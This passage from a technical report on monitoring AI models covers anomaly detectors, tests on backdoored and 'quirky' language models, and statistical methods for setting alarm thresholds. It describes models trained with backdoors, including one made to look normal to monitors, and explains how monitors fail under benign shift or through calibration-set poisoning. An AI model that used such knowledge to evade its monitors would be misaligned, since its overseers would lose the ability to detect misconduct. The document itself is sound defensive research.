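All of these scores measure how unfamiliar the activations are, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag unusual reasons for an output. ARC explains the idea with a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. On the trusted examples, the predicted pictures show a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If a robber swaps it for a replica, the predicted picture looks the same, but for a different reason. The monitor would find an explanation that accounts for the trusted predictions, then test whether it also accounts for the new one.

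In ARC's more formal version, f(x) is a number that the model computes, such as its confidence that the diamond will stay visible. On the trusted set, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the monitor checks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons explain, and flags the input if much of the difference is left unexplained.

A monitor that checks the reason for a model's answer could tolerate harder questions. For example, a model may add two six-digit numbers with the same procedure it uses for two-digit ones. The activations would be far apart, but the reason for the answer would be the same, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

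The main obstacle is still the lack of a definition of a "reason", and Erik Jenner calls finding that definition arguably the largest part of the problem. Without it, experiments have had to use substitutes, mostly the distance scores described above. Jenner also lists the shift between trusted inputs and normal untrusted ones as one factor that makes some detection tasks harder than others.

### The quirky-model experiments

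The closest test of these scores under benign shift uses the "quirky" models, with their reliable Alice and faulty Bob. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built the first ones for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained eight language models on each of 12 tasks, for a total of 96 quirky models. Every task has a measure of difficulty. In the addition task, for example, a question is harder when the smaller of the two numbers is larger. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for Bob, 12 + 14 = 36.

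Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers to easy questions. They listed every probe's output for each question, fitted a normal distribution to the lists for Alice's easy questions, and scored new questions by their Mahalanobis distance from that distribution. The method is an anomaly monitor even though it uses probes, because they fitted it without any of Bob's answers. Its average AUROC for separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

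In their version with varied names, Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They again fitted the detectors to easy questions (below the 25th percentile of difficulty) and tested them on hard ones (above the 75th). The table gives the mean AUROC over tasks for some of the detectors.

| Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
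| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Count of unseen sparse-autoencoder features | not reported | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance on attribution effects | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution effects | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Quantum entropy (also uses unlabelled test inputs) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The attribution effects are meant to better capture why the model gives its answer. They estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if one component's output were replaced, for example with its average. They worked about as well as activations on Mistral but worse on Llama.

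The quantum entropy score did best, but its advantage may not hold on real traffic. The score is based on directions in which a batch of new inputs varies more than the trusted set does. Bad cases were common in these tests, so they could produce much of that extra variation. Where nearly every input is harmless, most of it would come from benign shift, and the score could flag the new harmless inputs instead.

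Results varied more between tasks than between most of the detectors. These are mean AUROCs by task:

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Population (is a city larger than a given size?) | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemisphere (is a city in the north?) | 0.804 | 0.524 |
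| Inference (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment (is a review positive?) | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Some of the figures for Llama are low because it never learned to answer differently for the two kinds of character on the SciQ, hemisphere and inference tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. This does not explain the low figures for Population and Sentiment, where Llama did learn the difference, or for SciQ on Mistral.

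SciQ and Population also had a very large accidental shift in how often the correct answer was "true". In SciQ, it was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. In Population, it was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. Activations in such a trusted set would barely vary along a direction that encodes "the answer is true", so Mahalanobis distance would give that direction great weight, and every hard question might score high whoever was answering. This could explain the near-random result for SciQ on Mistral. But Population had the same flip, and detection there worked on Mistral and failed on Llama. On Sentiment, detection failed on both models without a flip of that size. A severe benign shift may contribute to ranking collapse, but it does not reliably cause it, and collapse can happen without it.

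If one distance score fails on a task, switching to another is unlikely to help. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across tasks and layers and found that the results of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of unseen features. This suggests that the scores depend on much the same differences in the activations, although the correlations are between overall results and don't prove that the detectors flag the same individual questions. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attribution effects was lower, at 0.60, and the attribution detectors sometimes did better than chance where the activation detectors failed. Simply combining the two did not improve the results.

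### What AUROC among hard questions leaves out

An operator who fits a monitor to easy questions and sets its threshold on other easy questions needs to know how many hard harmless questions the monitor will flag. The AUROCs above do not measure this, because they compare hard bad questions only with hard harmless ones.

Suppose easy harmless questions score 10, hard harmless questions 15 and hard bad questions 18. Every hard bad question scores higher than every hard harmless one, so the AUROC among hard questions is 1. A threshold of 11, which no easy harmless question exceeds, flags every hard question, so the false-positive rate among hard harmless questions is 100%. If all hard questions instead score 10, the AUROC among them is 0.5 and the same threshold produces no false alarms.

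Raising the threshold to 16 would fix the first case if all bad questions were hard, but it would miss any easy bad questions that score 13. The AUROC is still 1 within each level of difficulty, but it is 0.75 for the whole mixture when all four groups are the same size.

EleutherAI's plots for Mistral on the Population task suggest that something like the first case occurs in practice. The main direction of variation in the layer 16 activations separated bad questions from harmless ones, and the second separated the trusted easy questions from the harmless hard ones. Mahalanobis distance combined over layers had an AUROC of 1.000 on this task, even though the harmless hard questions were visibly separate from the trusted set. The plots do not show how many of these hard questions would exceed a threshold set on easy questions.

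Johnston and colleagues report AUROC but no false-positive rate at such a threshold. Mallen and colleagues chose AUROC partly to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold, and warned in a footnote that picking one could be difficult when the monitor has seen only easy questions. The quirky-model experiments are therefore evidence about ranking collapse, but they don't measure the size of any threshold shift.

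### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues come closer to ARC's original aim by comparing how inputs depend on the model's weights, without looking at activations. Their method works as follows:

1. Record the model's answer to the new input.
2. Change the model's weights slightly and at random, many times, staying close to their trained values.
3. After each change, measure the model's loss on its original answer, which is high when the changed model finds that answer unlikely. Do the same for every trusted example.
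4. Correlate the new input's series of losses with the series for each trusted example, and average the correlations.

If the model processes the new input with the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, damaging those mechanisms should raise the loss on both. A low average correlation between the losses therefore makes the input suspicious.

Functional attribution detected backdoors well. In one test, a language model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography described a software engineer. The method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance. In another, the researchers had trained the model to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active, and the AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.660 respectively. Functional attribution also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky addition. But neither experiment measures tolerance of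 benign shift, because the addition test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the harmless conversations in the backdoor tests came from the same source as the trusted ones.

According to the theory behind the method, trusted examples depend heavily on certain combinations of weights, and even small changes to these make the model worse at ordinary tasks. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour intact has to rely mostly on other combinations, which the trusted examples hardly constrain. The method should therefore tolerate a harder version of a familiar task, which uses the same weights, but it might flag a harmless skill that the trusted set never exercises. If every trusted prompt is an English history question, the weights that the model uses to translate Finnish may be almost as unconstrained as those of a backdoor.

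The conference summary by Keenan and colleagues lists catching out-of-distribution inputs among the method's abilities. In the paper's main example, a classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle received photographs of house numbers, which formed their own clusters far from the familiar images. An alarm is appropriate there because none of the ten possible answers is right. A language model that gets its first chemistry question usually has a right answer available, so the same sensitivity could produce a false alarm.

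In one of the paper's robustness tests, the researchers created a harmless difference between trusted and test inputs by adding random noise to only the trusted images. With the strongest noise, the AUROC stayed at about 0.98 for the version that averages all the correlations, but fell from 0.997 to 0.717 for a version that averages within each class and keeps the highest result. A monitor's tolerance of harmless change can therefore depend on how it combines its correlations.

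The threshold needs separate testing too. For the main image results, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best defence rating, which requires knowing which test cases are bad. For practical use, they suggest a threshold that flags a set share of the trusted set, such as 5%, or one that adapts to recent scores. Setting the threshold from the trusted set has the same weakness as setting any threshold on easy examples.

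The method's running time limits where an operator can use it. It took about 12 seconds per input on a model with two billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues propose it as a second check on inputs that a faster monitor has already flagged. That would leave fewer false alarms to review only if the second check clears harmless inputs that the first one flags, and both might flag an input because of the same new field.

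### Counting changed inputs as normal

Researchers working on image classifiers have already had to decide whether a changed but legitimate input should count as an anomaly. For years, benchmarks either left out familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions or treated them as anomalies. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argued in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this contradicts machine learning's main goal of working beyond the training data. In their "full-spectrum" setting, a detector has to flag new kinds of object but accept familiar kinds in a new style.

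One benchmark simulates a system trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single collection in the Valencia region of Spain. It treats chest X-rays from other hospitals and machines as normal, and X-rays of hands as anomalies. An equivalent test for an activation monitor would include harder questions, longer documents and new fields among the harmless cases.

Detectors often perform poorly when normal inputs shift. On a benchmark of handwritten and printed digits, a leading detector of the time accepted everything, including photographs that contained no digits. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods on large image collections and found that the full-spectrum setting was a significant challenge for all current approaches. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that every detector it tested reacted to corrupted versions of familiar photographs. In *Tracking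 the Discriminative Axis* (2026), eight common detectors had average AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.72 on images with this kind of shift, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats shifted normal images as an added difficulty.

Yang and colleagues respond with a score that subtracts style from overall familiarity:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

The first term measures how common the input's high-level features are. These features reflect both meaning and style. The second term measures how common the input's low-level statistics are, and these mostly reflect style. If meaning and style are independent, subtracting the second term from the first leaves a score that depends only on meaning, and a low score suggests a new kind of object. For images, the early layers of a network are a convenient measure of style. For text, the monitor's builder would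 first have to find activations that track length or format but carry no information about harm.

Researchers still disagree about whether shifted images should count as normal or anomalous. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes some studies that count them all as normal, others that count them all as anomalies, and more recent ones that sort them individually. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for detecting them because they can make a network unreliable. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a middle position, called failure detection, in which a shifted image counts as normal only if the classifier still labels it correctly.

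The choice depends on what the alarm is meant to catch. A model that makes an honest mistake on a hard chemistry question is unreliable, but it has not misbehaved. If reviewers are looking for misconduct, an alarm on that question spends part of their review budget on a harmless input. An operator who also wants warnings about unreliable answers can run a second monitor with its own budget.

The metrics in full-spectrum benchmarks also don't quite match what an operator needs. Besides AUROC, Zhang and colleagues report the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, but an operator with only harmless examples cannot find that threshold. It would be more useful to set the threshold on the original harmless inputs and count how many of the changed harmless inputs score above it.

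## Setting the first threshold from benign examples alone

An operator can set a threshold without any labelled bad cases, because the false-positive rate depends only on how harmless cases score. The work has five steps:

1. Fit the score on the trusted set, or on labelled data for a probe. Choosing the layer and the pooling method belongs to this step.
2. Freeze everything that affects the score, including the model's own weights and the prompt template.
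3. Score a calibration set of harmless cases that played no part in the fitting, with one score per alarm unit.
4. Choose the threshold from those scores by a rule decided beforehand.
5. Test the threshold once on further harmless cases, and on any bad cases available.

For language models that screen email, *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends freezing the new version after any change to the scoring model or its prompt, then recalibrating on fresh harmless examples.

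Freezing the scoring function rules out scores that depend on which other new inputs arrive. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several common anomaly detectors have no fixed scoring function after training, so the guarantees below don't cover them. The quantum entropy score from the quirky-model experiments seems to have the same problem, because it compares a whole batch of new inputs with the trusted set.

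The test happens only once because adjusting the threshold after seeing the result turns the test cases into calibration cases. A small test also leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. At a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, Gao saw no false alarms on 75 harmless test cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.8%.

### Why the fitted examples cannot set the threshold

In the earlier Mahalanobis example, with 200 trusted examples in 100 directions, the squared distance averaged 99.5 for the fitted examples and about 204 for new ones. The fitted examples have smaller distances because each one shifts the estimated centre towards itself and increases the estimated spread in its own direction.

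Suppose the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of the fitted examples. That puts it at a squared distance of about 122, which about 99% of new harmless examples exceed even though the inputs haven't shifted. To flag only 1% of new harmless examples, the threshold would have to be near 320. Even with 2,000 fitted examples, a threshold meant to flag 1% would flag about 3.6% of new harmless examples.

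Probes need calibration examples separate from their training data too, because training lowers the scores of the harmless examples it uses, and a flexible probe can partly memorise them.

When harmless examples are scarce, keeping some out of the fitting can leave too few to fit the detector well. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe cross-conformal calibration, which divides the examples into, say, ten groups and scores each group with a detector fitted on the other nine. This uses the data more fully than a clean split but gives weaker guarantees.

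### The empirical quantile

The obvious rule is to set the threshold so that the target share of calibration scores exceeds it. With 500 calibration cases and a 1% target, five scores should lie above the threshold, so it is set at the sixth-highest score.

Only five of the 500 cases score above the threshold, and another 500 from the same source would have given a different sixth-highest score. In nine out of ten such calibration sets, the threshold's true false-positive rate would lie between about 0.5% and 2.1%, which is 5,000 to 21,000 false alarms a day for the service with a million daily requests.

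In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this rule on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 points, about half of them harmless. The target false-alarm rate was 5%, but only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the actual rate below that. Choosing the threshold by its average error over five folds of the data, a common remedy for overfitting, did no better.

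The relative error in the false-alarm rate depends on how many calibration cases the operator expects above the threshold, which is the number of cases times the target rate. If the operator expects 100, the true rate typically differs from the target by about a tenth of the target. Reaching that accuracy with a 1% target requires 10,000 calibration cases.

### The conformal p-value

A conformal p-value turns a new score s into its rank among the n calibration scores:

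p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

If three of 500 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 4/501, or about 0.8%. The monitor raises an alarm when p is at or below the target rate α, so it would raise one here if α were 1%.

Adding the new case to the n calibration cases makes n + 1 in all. If the new case is harmless and exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it takes one of the top k places is k/(n + 1), so the chance of a p-value at or below α is at most α. The rule therefore limits false positives whatever the distribution of the scores or the quality of the monitor. Even a useless monitor would have the right false-positive rate, though it would miss nearly all harmful cases.

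When only ten requests in a million are bad, a case with a p-value of 0.8% is still almost certainly harmless, so the p-value is not the probability that the case is harmless.

With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new score exceeds every calibration score. With 500 cases, p can never fall below about 0.2%, so a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm target would never raise an alarm. At least 999 cases are needed for an alarm to be possible at that target.

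The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare it to a promise that a method works on average across many researchers, each with their own data. Such a promise may not satisfy any one of them. With 100 calibration cases and a 10% target, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 15% for about one calibration set in eighteen. An operator who keeps one threshold for months depends on a single calibration set.

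### A threshold that holds with stated confidence

The order-statistic rule accounts for the possibility of an unlucky calibration set. The operator chooses a target false-positive rate α and an acceptable probability δ, such as 5%, of exceeding it. The rule then gives a threshold whose true false-positive rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

Let m be the number of independent harmless alarm units in the calibration set, and let the threshold be the r-th highest of their scores. The monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above it. The true rate exceeds α only if fewer than r calibration scores landed in the top α of all harmless scores. The chance of that is a binomial sum:

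P(true rate > α) ≤ Σ C(m, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)^(m − j), for j from 0 to r − 1

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from m. Equivalently, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1, whose average is r/(m + 1). The operator takes the largest r for which the 95th percentile of this distribution is at most α.

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proved this kind of guarantee for conformal methods and traced it to much older statistical work on tolerance regions. In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) reached the same threshold for image detectors by searching for a stricter cut-off on the p-value.

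With 100 calibration units, the possible thresholds look like this:

| Threshold | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1.0% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 2nd highest | 2.0% | 3.7% | under 0.1% |
| 3rd highest | 3.0% | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| 5th highest | 5.0% | 43.6% | 2.4% |
| 6th highest | 5.9% | 61.6% | 5.8% |

With 100 calibration units, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% has to set the threshold at the second-highest score, because the rate at the third-highest would exceed 5% too often. For a 10% target, the operator can use the fifth-highest score. Gao used these two thresholds on an agent monitor with 100 calibration units, where the upper bounds on the true false-alarm rate were 4.7% and 8.9%.

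The table also covers the simpler rules. For a 5% target, the empirical quantile picks the sixth-highest score and the conformal p-value picks the fifth-highest. The order-statistic rule is much less likely than either to exceed the target, but its average false-alarm rate is only 2%, so it gives up some detection that a 5% rate would allow. More calibration units reduce this loss. With 372 units in another of Gao's tests, the rule picked the twelfth-highest score, for an average rate of 3.2%.

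If even the highest score is not a safe enough threshold, no lower one can be, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. The highest score fails when none of the m units landed in the top α, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Setting this to at most δ gives the minimum number of units:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Target false-positive rate | Harmless units needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
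| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Meeting the earlier cap of 0.059%, based on what five reviewers could handle, would require about 5,100 units. These sizes are minimums. At the minimum, a single calibration case determines the threshold, and the average true rate is only about a third of the target.

Gao had only 23 harmless units for an agent that worked in a web browser. The monitor ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.874. But a threshold set at the highest of the 23 scores has a 31% chance of a long-run false-alarm rate above 5%, and a 9% chance of one above 10%. With 23 units, the lowest upper limit on that rate that can be claimed at 95% confidence is about 12%. Gao therefore set no threshold, and did not report the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. An operator in this position can record the scores and collect more harmless cases while people or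 another monitor do the checking. Bista and colleagues suggest collecting at least 1,000 harmless examples for a 1% target, with full human review until that number is reached.

The order-statistic rule covers one target rate chosen in advance. An operator who wants several thresholds from the same calibration set, such as one for logging and another for blocking, needs a correction that holds for all of them at once. Bates and colleagues provide a correction that, with 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

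### Tied scores

When many cases share a score, a threshold flags all of them or none. The conformal p-value and the order-statistic rule both produce fewer alarms when scores tie, because the p-value counts tied scores as at least as high as the new score and the order-statistic rule flags only scores strictly above the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that with ties, the Beta distribution bounds the true rate instead of describing it exactly.

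Conformal p-values can greatly reduce detection. Bista and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was malicious. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data gave actual rates of 4.0% for Claude and 1.5% for GPT-4o. Conformal p-values lowered these to 0.8% and 0.1%, but GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

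Breaking ties at random recovered much of the loss for GPT-4o, with 80.0% detection and 1.1% false alarms. But 17.2% of the decisions depended on the random draw, so the same email could pass one day and raise an alarm the next. A finer score is better where it is practical. In a separate test, averaging three runs of GPT-4o instead of using one raised conformal detection from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false alarms still at about 0.5%.

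These were text classifiers. Activation scores usually have many decimal places, so ties should be rarer, but they can still be frequent if the score is a count of unseen features or if the software rounds or caps it.

### Repeated examples from one task

The sample sizes above are counts of independent units. Suppose an operator collects 60 harmless prompts by writing ten versions of each of six requests. If all ten versions of a request score the same, the calibration set effectively contains six units. A threshold set at the highest score then has a 0.95⁶, or 74%, chance of a true false-alarm rate above 5%, while the operator believed that chance was under 5%.

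This mistake is easy to make with agent data, because one task produces many scores. In Gao's browser data, 2,237 scored steps in the test set came from 173 runs, and the harmless runs followed only 28 task templates. Setting the threshold using each task's highest score, as described earlier, avoids the mistake.

The order-statistic rule requires independent units from the population that the monitor will screen, so exchangeability alone is not enough. For example, if the operator picks one customer at random and takes every calibration case from that customer, the cases are exchangeable with each other but represent only that customer.

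Related examples can also leak between fitting and calibration. In a dataset about predicting refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in the official test set also occurred in the training set. Removing them barely changed the results, but an operator should still split data by task or request before fitting, so that variants of one prompt stay in the same split.

### Very low rates

A target of 0.01% needs nearly 30,000 harmless units at 95% confidence. Extreme-value methods try to reach such rates with fewer by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it. For a wide range of distributions, scores S above a high level u roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

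P(S > u + y) ≈ P(S > u) · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far scores typically go beyond u, and the shape ξ describes how slowly the tail thins out. When ξ is 0, the tail is exponential.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration scores exceed u, and the operator wants a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. With an exponential tail, the threshold is u + 6.2σ. If the shape parameter ξ is 0.2, the threshold is u + 12.3σ, and if ξ is −0.2, it is u + 3.6σ. Fifty scores are too few to tell these shapes apart reliably, because the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.14. An operator who assumes an exponential tail when ξ is really 0.2 will get a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, nearly nine times the target.

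The highest scores in harmless traffic may also come from a few rare kinds of request, such as prompts in an uncommon language. A smooth curve fitted to more ordinary prompts does little to predict how these will score. If one request in 5,000 is of such a kind and always scores high enough to trigger the alarm, these requests alone produce a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, and a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of them.

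Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a related method that smooths the calibration scores and can produce p-values below 1/(n + 1). They warn that it has no guarantee in finite samples. Gao does not extend the tail at all. An extrapolated threshold may still be a reasonable starting point if a false alarm causes little trouble and someone counts the alarms from the first day, but it is a poor basis for automatic blocking.

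### Bad cases in the calibration set

A set of thousands of benign examples usually comes from real traffic, where nobody has checked each one. Any harmful examples among them tend to score high, which raises the threshold. The false-positive rate stays within its limit, but the monitor misses more harmful inputs.

With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, the conformal threshold is the tenth-highest score. If the calibration set includes five undetected bad cases and they have the five highest scores, the threshold is the fifth-highest harmless score, and the false-positive rate falls to about 0.5%. If ten bad cases have the ten highest scores, the threshold is the lowest of those ten. The monitor then raises almost no false alarms, but it misses every bad case that scores below that threshold.

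The danger therefore depends on how the share of bad requests compares with the target rate. If ten requests in a million are bad, a random sample of 2,995 has only a 3% chance of containing one. If one in a thousand is bad, the sample would contain about three, and the order-statistic rule for a 0.1% target uses the single highest score, which would probably come from a bad request. An attacker who knows when calibration happens could cause this deliberately. Bista and colleagues name such poisoning as a threat but do not measure its effect.

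Careless cleaning causes the opposite error by setting the threshold too low. Suppose all 999 cases are harmless, but a reviewer discards the ten highest-scoring ones because they look odd. The new threshold is the nineteenth-highest of the original scores, and the true false-alarm rate is about 1.9%. Reviewers should look closely at the highest-scoring calibration cases, since these determine the threshold, but remove only those they can show to be bad.

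How an operator confirms that cases are harmless can have a similar effect. If "confirmed harmless" means that an older monitor let the case through, the calibration set will lack the harmless cases that tend to raise alarms. Bista and colleagues suggest sampling the set so that its mix of features matches the traffic the monitor will face.

### Controlling the share of false alarms in a batch

An operator who reviews cases in batches can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of N cases and a target share q, it works as follows:

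1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/N.
3. Flag the k cases with the smallest p-values.

The cut-off loosens when many cases in the batch look suspicious. If every case is harmless, the chance of any alarm is at most q.

*GridAnchor* (2026) applies the procedure to messages from AI agents that run energy systems. It computes a p-value for each claim in a set of three messages by comparing the claim only with clean claims of the same type. It flags a message if the procedure flags any of its claims.

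All the p-values in a batch share one calibration set, so if the calibration scores happen to be low, every p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate despite this dependence, though again only on average over calibration sets. The same dependence invalidates the standard form of Fisher's combination test, which multiplies p-values together to test whether a batch contains any anomaly. For a large batch three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed to raise false alarms on 5% of anomaly-free batches raises them on 20.5%. With the worst 10% of calibration sets, the rate is at least 72%. An operator who wants to combine the p-values of an agent's many steps should therefore avoid the standard test.

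When misconduct is rare, the procedure requires many calibration cases and a very accurate monitor. Suppose the operator of the service with ten bad requests in a million wants half of the alarms to be true, and hopes to catch eight bad requests with eight false alarms. The sixteenth-smallest p-value then has to be at most 16 × 0.5/1,000,000, or 0.000008, which is impossible without about 125,000 calibration cases. The monitor also has to score those eight bad requests above all but a handful of the million harmless ones. If it can't, the procedure will flag little or nothing because of the base-rate problem Axelsson described.

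### Alarms over a whole output

Some monitors check an answer repeatedly as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Alarms are then counted per answer, and the operator wants to limit the share of harmless answers that ever raise one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method called risk control to set a single threshold for every step that limits this share.

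For each candidate threshold, they count the share of harmless calibration answers that would raise at least one alarm. Call this share R. With n harmless answers and a target rate ε, they choose the threshold that is quickest to raise an alarm while satisfying

n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With 199 answers and a 5% target, at most nine answers may raise an alarm. The conformal p-value would give the same threshold if each answer were scored by its most suspicious step. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. A stricter version replaces the left-hand side with an upper confidence bound on the true rate, so that the limit holds with a stated probability.

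Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on step-by-step mathematics and on harmful conversations, mostly using scores from a separate checking model instead of activations. The simpler version kept false alarms within the target on average, and the stricter one did so with the stated confidence. A more elaborate method, which learns how scores develop at every step, caught more of the wrong mathematical answers than the single threshold did, but caught them later. The single threshold stopped wrong answers about halfway through.

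Detection depended heavily on the score. The monitor caught nearly everything on one set of harmful text when it used a checking model trained for that task. It caught fewer than 80% on conversations from people trying to provoke harmful replies, where it used a general-purpose checking model. The researchers also tried a signal that the writing model already produces, the probability it gave to its least likely word in each step. At a 30% false-alarm rate, this caught about half of the wrong mathematical answers, compared with over 90% for the separate checker. That signal is much cruder than a trained probe, so the result doesn't show how well activations would work.

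A single threshold does not adjust for scores that tend to rise or fall as an answer gets longer. Like any false-alarm budget for a whole task, it is also reliable only while answers stay about as long as they were during calibration.

### The assumption behind every rule

Each of these rules assumes that new harmless cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Bista and colleagues tested what happens when the distributions differ, using two collections of legitimate email. A text classifier with a 1% target flagged 1.1% of the emails in one collection when calibrated on emails from the same source, and 2.1% when calibrated on the other collection. With the collections swapped, GPT-4o's rate rose from 0.1% to 1.7%. But Claude's rate stayed below 1% whichever collection was used for calibration.

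The stricter guarantee failed in the same way for Gao's agent monitor. The threshold was set for a 10% target, with 95% confidence that the true false alarm rate was below 8.9%. On the test tasks, 14 of 75 harmless units (18.7%) raised an alarm. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate that high would have been only 0.2%.

If the old and new distributions of harmless cases differ by at most ε in the probability they give to any event, the conformal rule's false-positive rate is at most the target rate α plus ε. With a 1% target and a difference of 0.1, the rate could reach 11%. Collecting more calibration cases from the old distribution makes the estimate of the old rate more precise but doesn't reduce ε. Weighted p-values can correct for some changes that an operator can describe in advance.

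## How a change in legitimate inputs moves the false-positive rate

The limit of α + ε is a worst case, and after a large change in inputs it allows almost any false-positive rate. A simple model of the scores gives a better estimate. Several experiments have measured the rate on harder questions, new sources of data, legitimate work on dangerous topics and new agent tasks. Very long inputs, like those in the Gemini tests, can also shift scores, as can replacing the monitored model.

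### A worked example with normal scores

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution, and the operator sets the threshold z standard deviations above their average. For a 1% false-positive rate, z is 2.33. The inputs then change, so that the average rises by d of the old standard deviations and the spread becomes r times as wide. The new false-positive rate is

1 − Φ((z − d)/r)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a rise of one standard deviation and no change in spread, this is 1 − Φ(1.33), or 9.2%.

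| Change in harmless scores | Threshold set for 0.1% | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rises by one standard deviation | 1.8% | 9.2% | 26% |
| Spread becomes 1.5 times as wide | 2.0% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Both | 8.2% | 18.8% | 33% |

A rise of one standard deviation in the average score multiplies the false-positive rate by about 5 at the 5% threshold, 9 at the 1% threshold and 18 at the 0.1% threshold, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster the further it is from the average. Rare misconduct calls for strict thresholds, which are the most sensitive to benign shift. For the five reviewers who could handle a rate of 0.059%, the same rise would bring the rate to 1.2%, or about 12,000 false alarms a day instead of 592.

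A wider spread multiplies the false-positive rate by more at stricter thresholds, and an operator who tracks only the average score would not notice the change in spread. If harmless scores instead fall by one standard deviation, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate flags only 0.04% of them. If the scores of bad cases have fallen too, the monitor also misses more of those, so the lower false-positive rate can be mistaken for an improvement.

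### Telling a threshold shift from a ranking collapse

Suppose the scores of bad cases have the same spread as those of harmless cases but average 2.5 standard deviations higher. The next table starts from a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate.

| Change | AUROC | False positives at old threshold | Detection at old threshold | Detection after re-setting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 1% | 57% | 57% |
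| All scores rise by 1 | 0.96 | 9.2% | 88% | 57% |
| Only harmless scores rise by 1 | 0.86 | 9.2% | 57% | 20% |
| Only harmless scores rise by 2.5 | 0.50 | 57% | 57% | 1% |

If all scores rise by the same amount, raising the threshold by that amount fully corrects for the change. But if only the harmless scores rise, a rise of 2.5 is enough that the scores no longer distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones, and moving the threshold can't fix that. Many real changes fall between these two cases.

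The false-positive rate is 9.2% whether all scores rise by 1 or only the harmless ones do, so it can't show whether a new threshold would be enough. To find out, the operator needs bad cases as well:

1. Collect harmless and bad cases that have both undergone the change, such as requests in the new field.
2. Use some of the harmless cases to set a new threshold at the original false-positive rate.
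3. Measure the false-positive rate on the remaining harmless cases and the detection rate on the bad ones.

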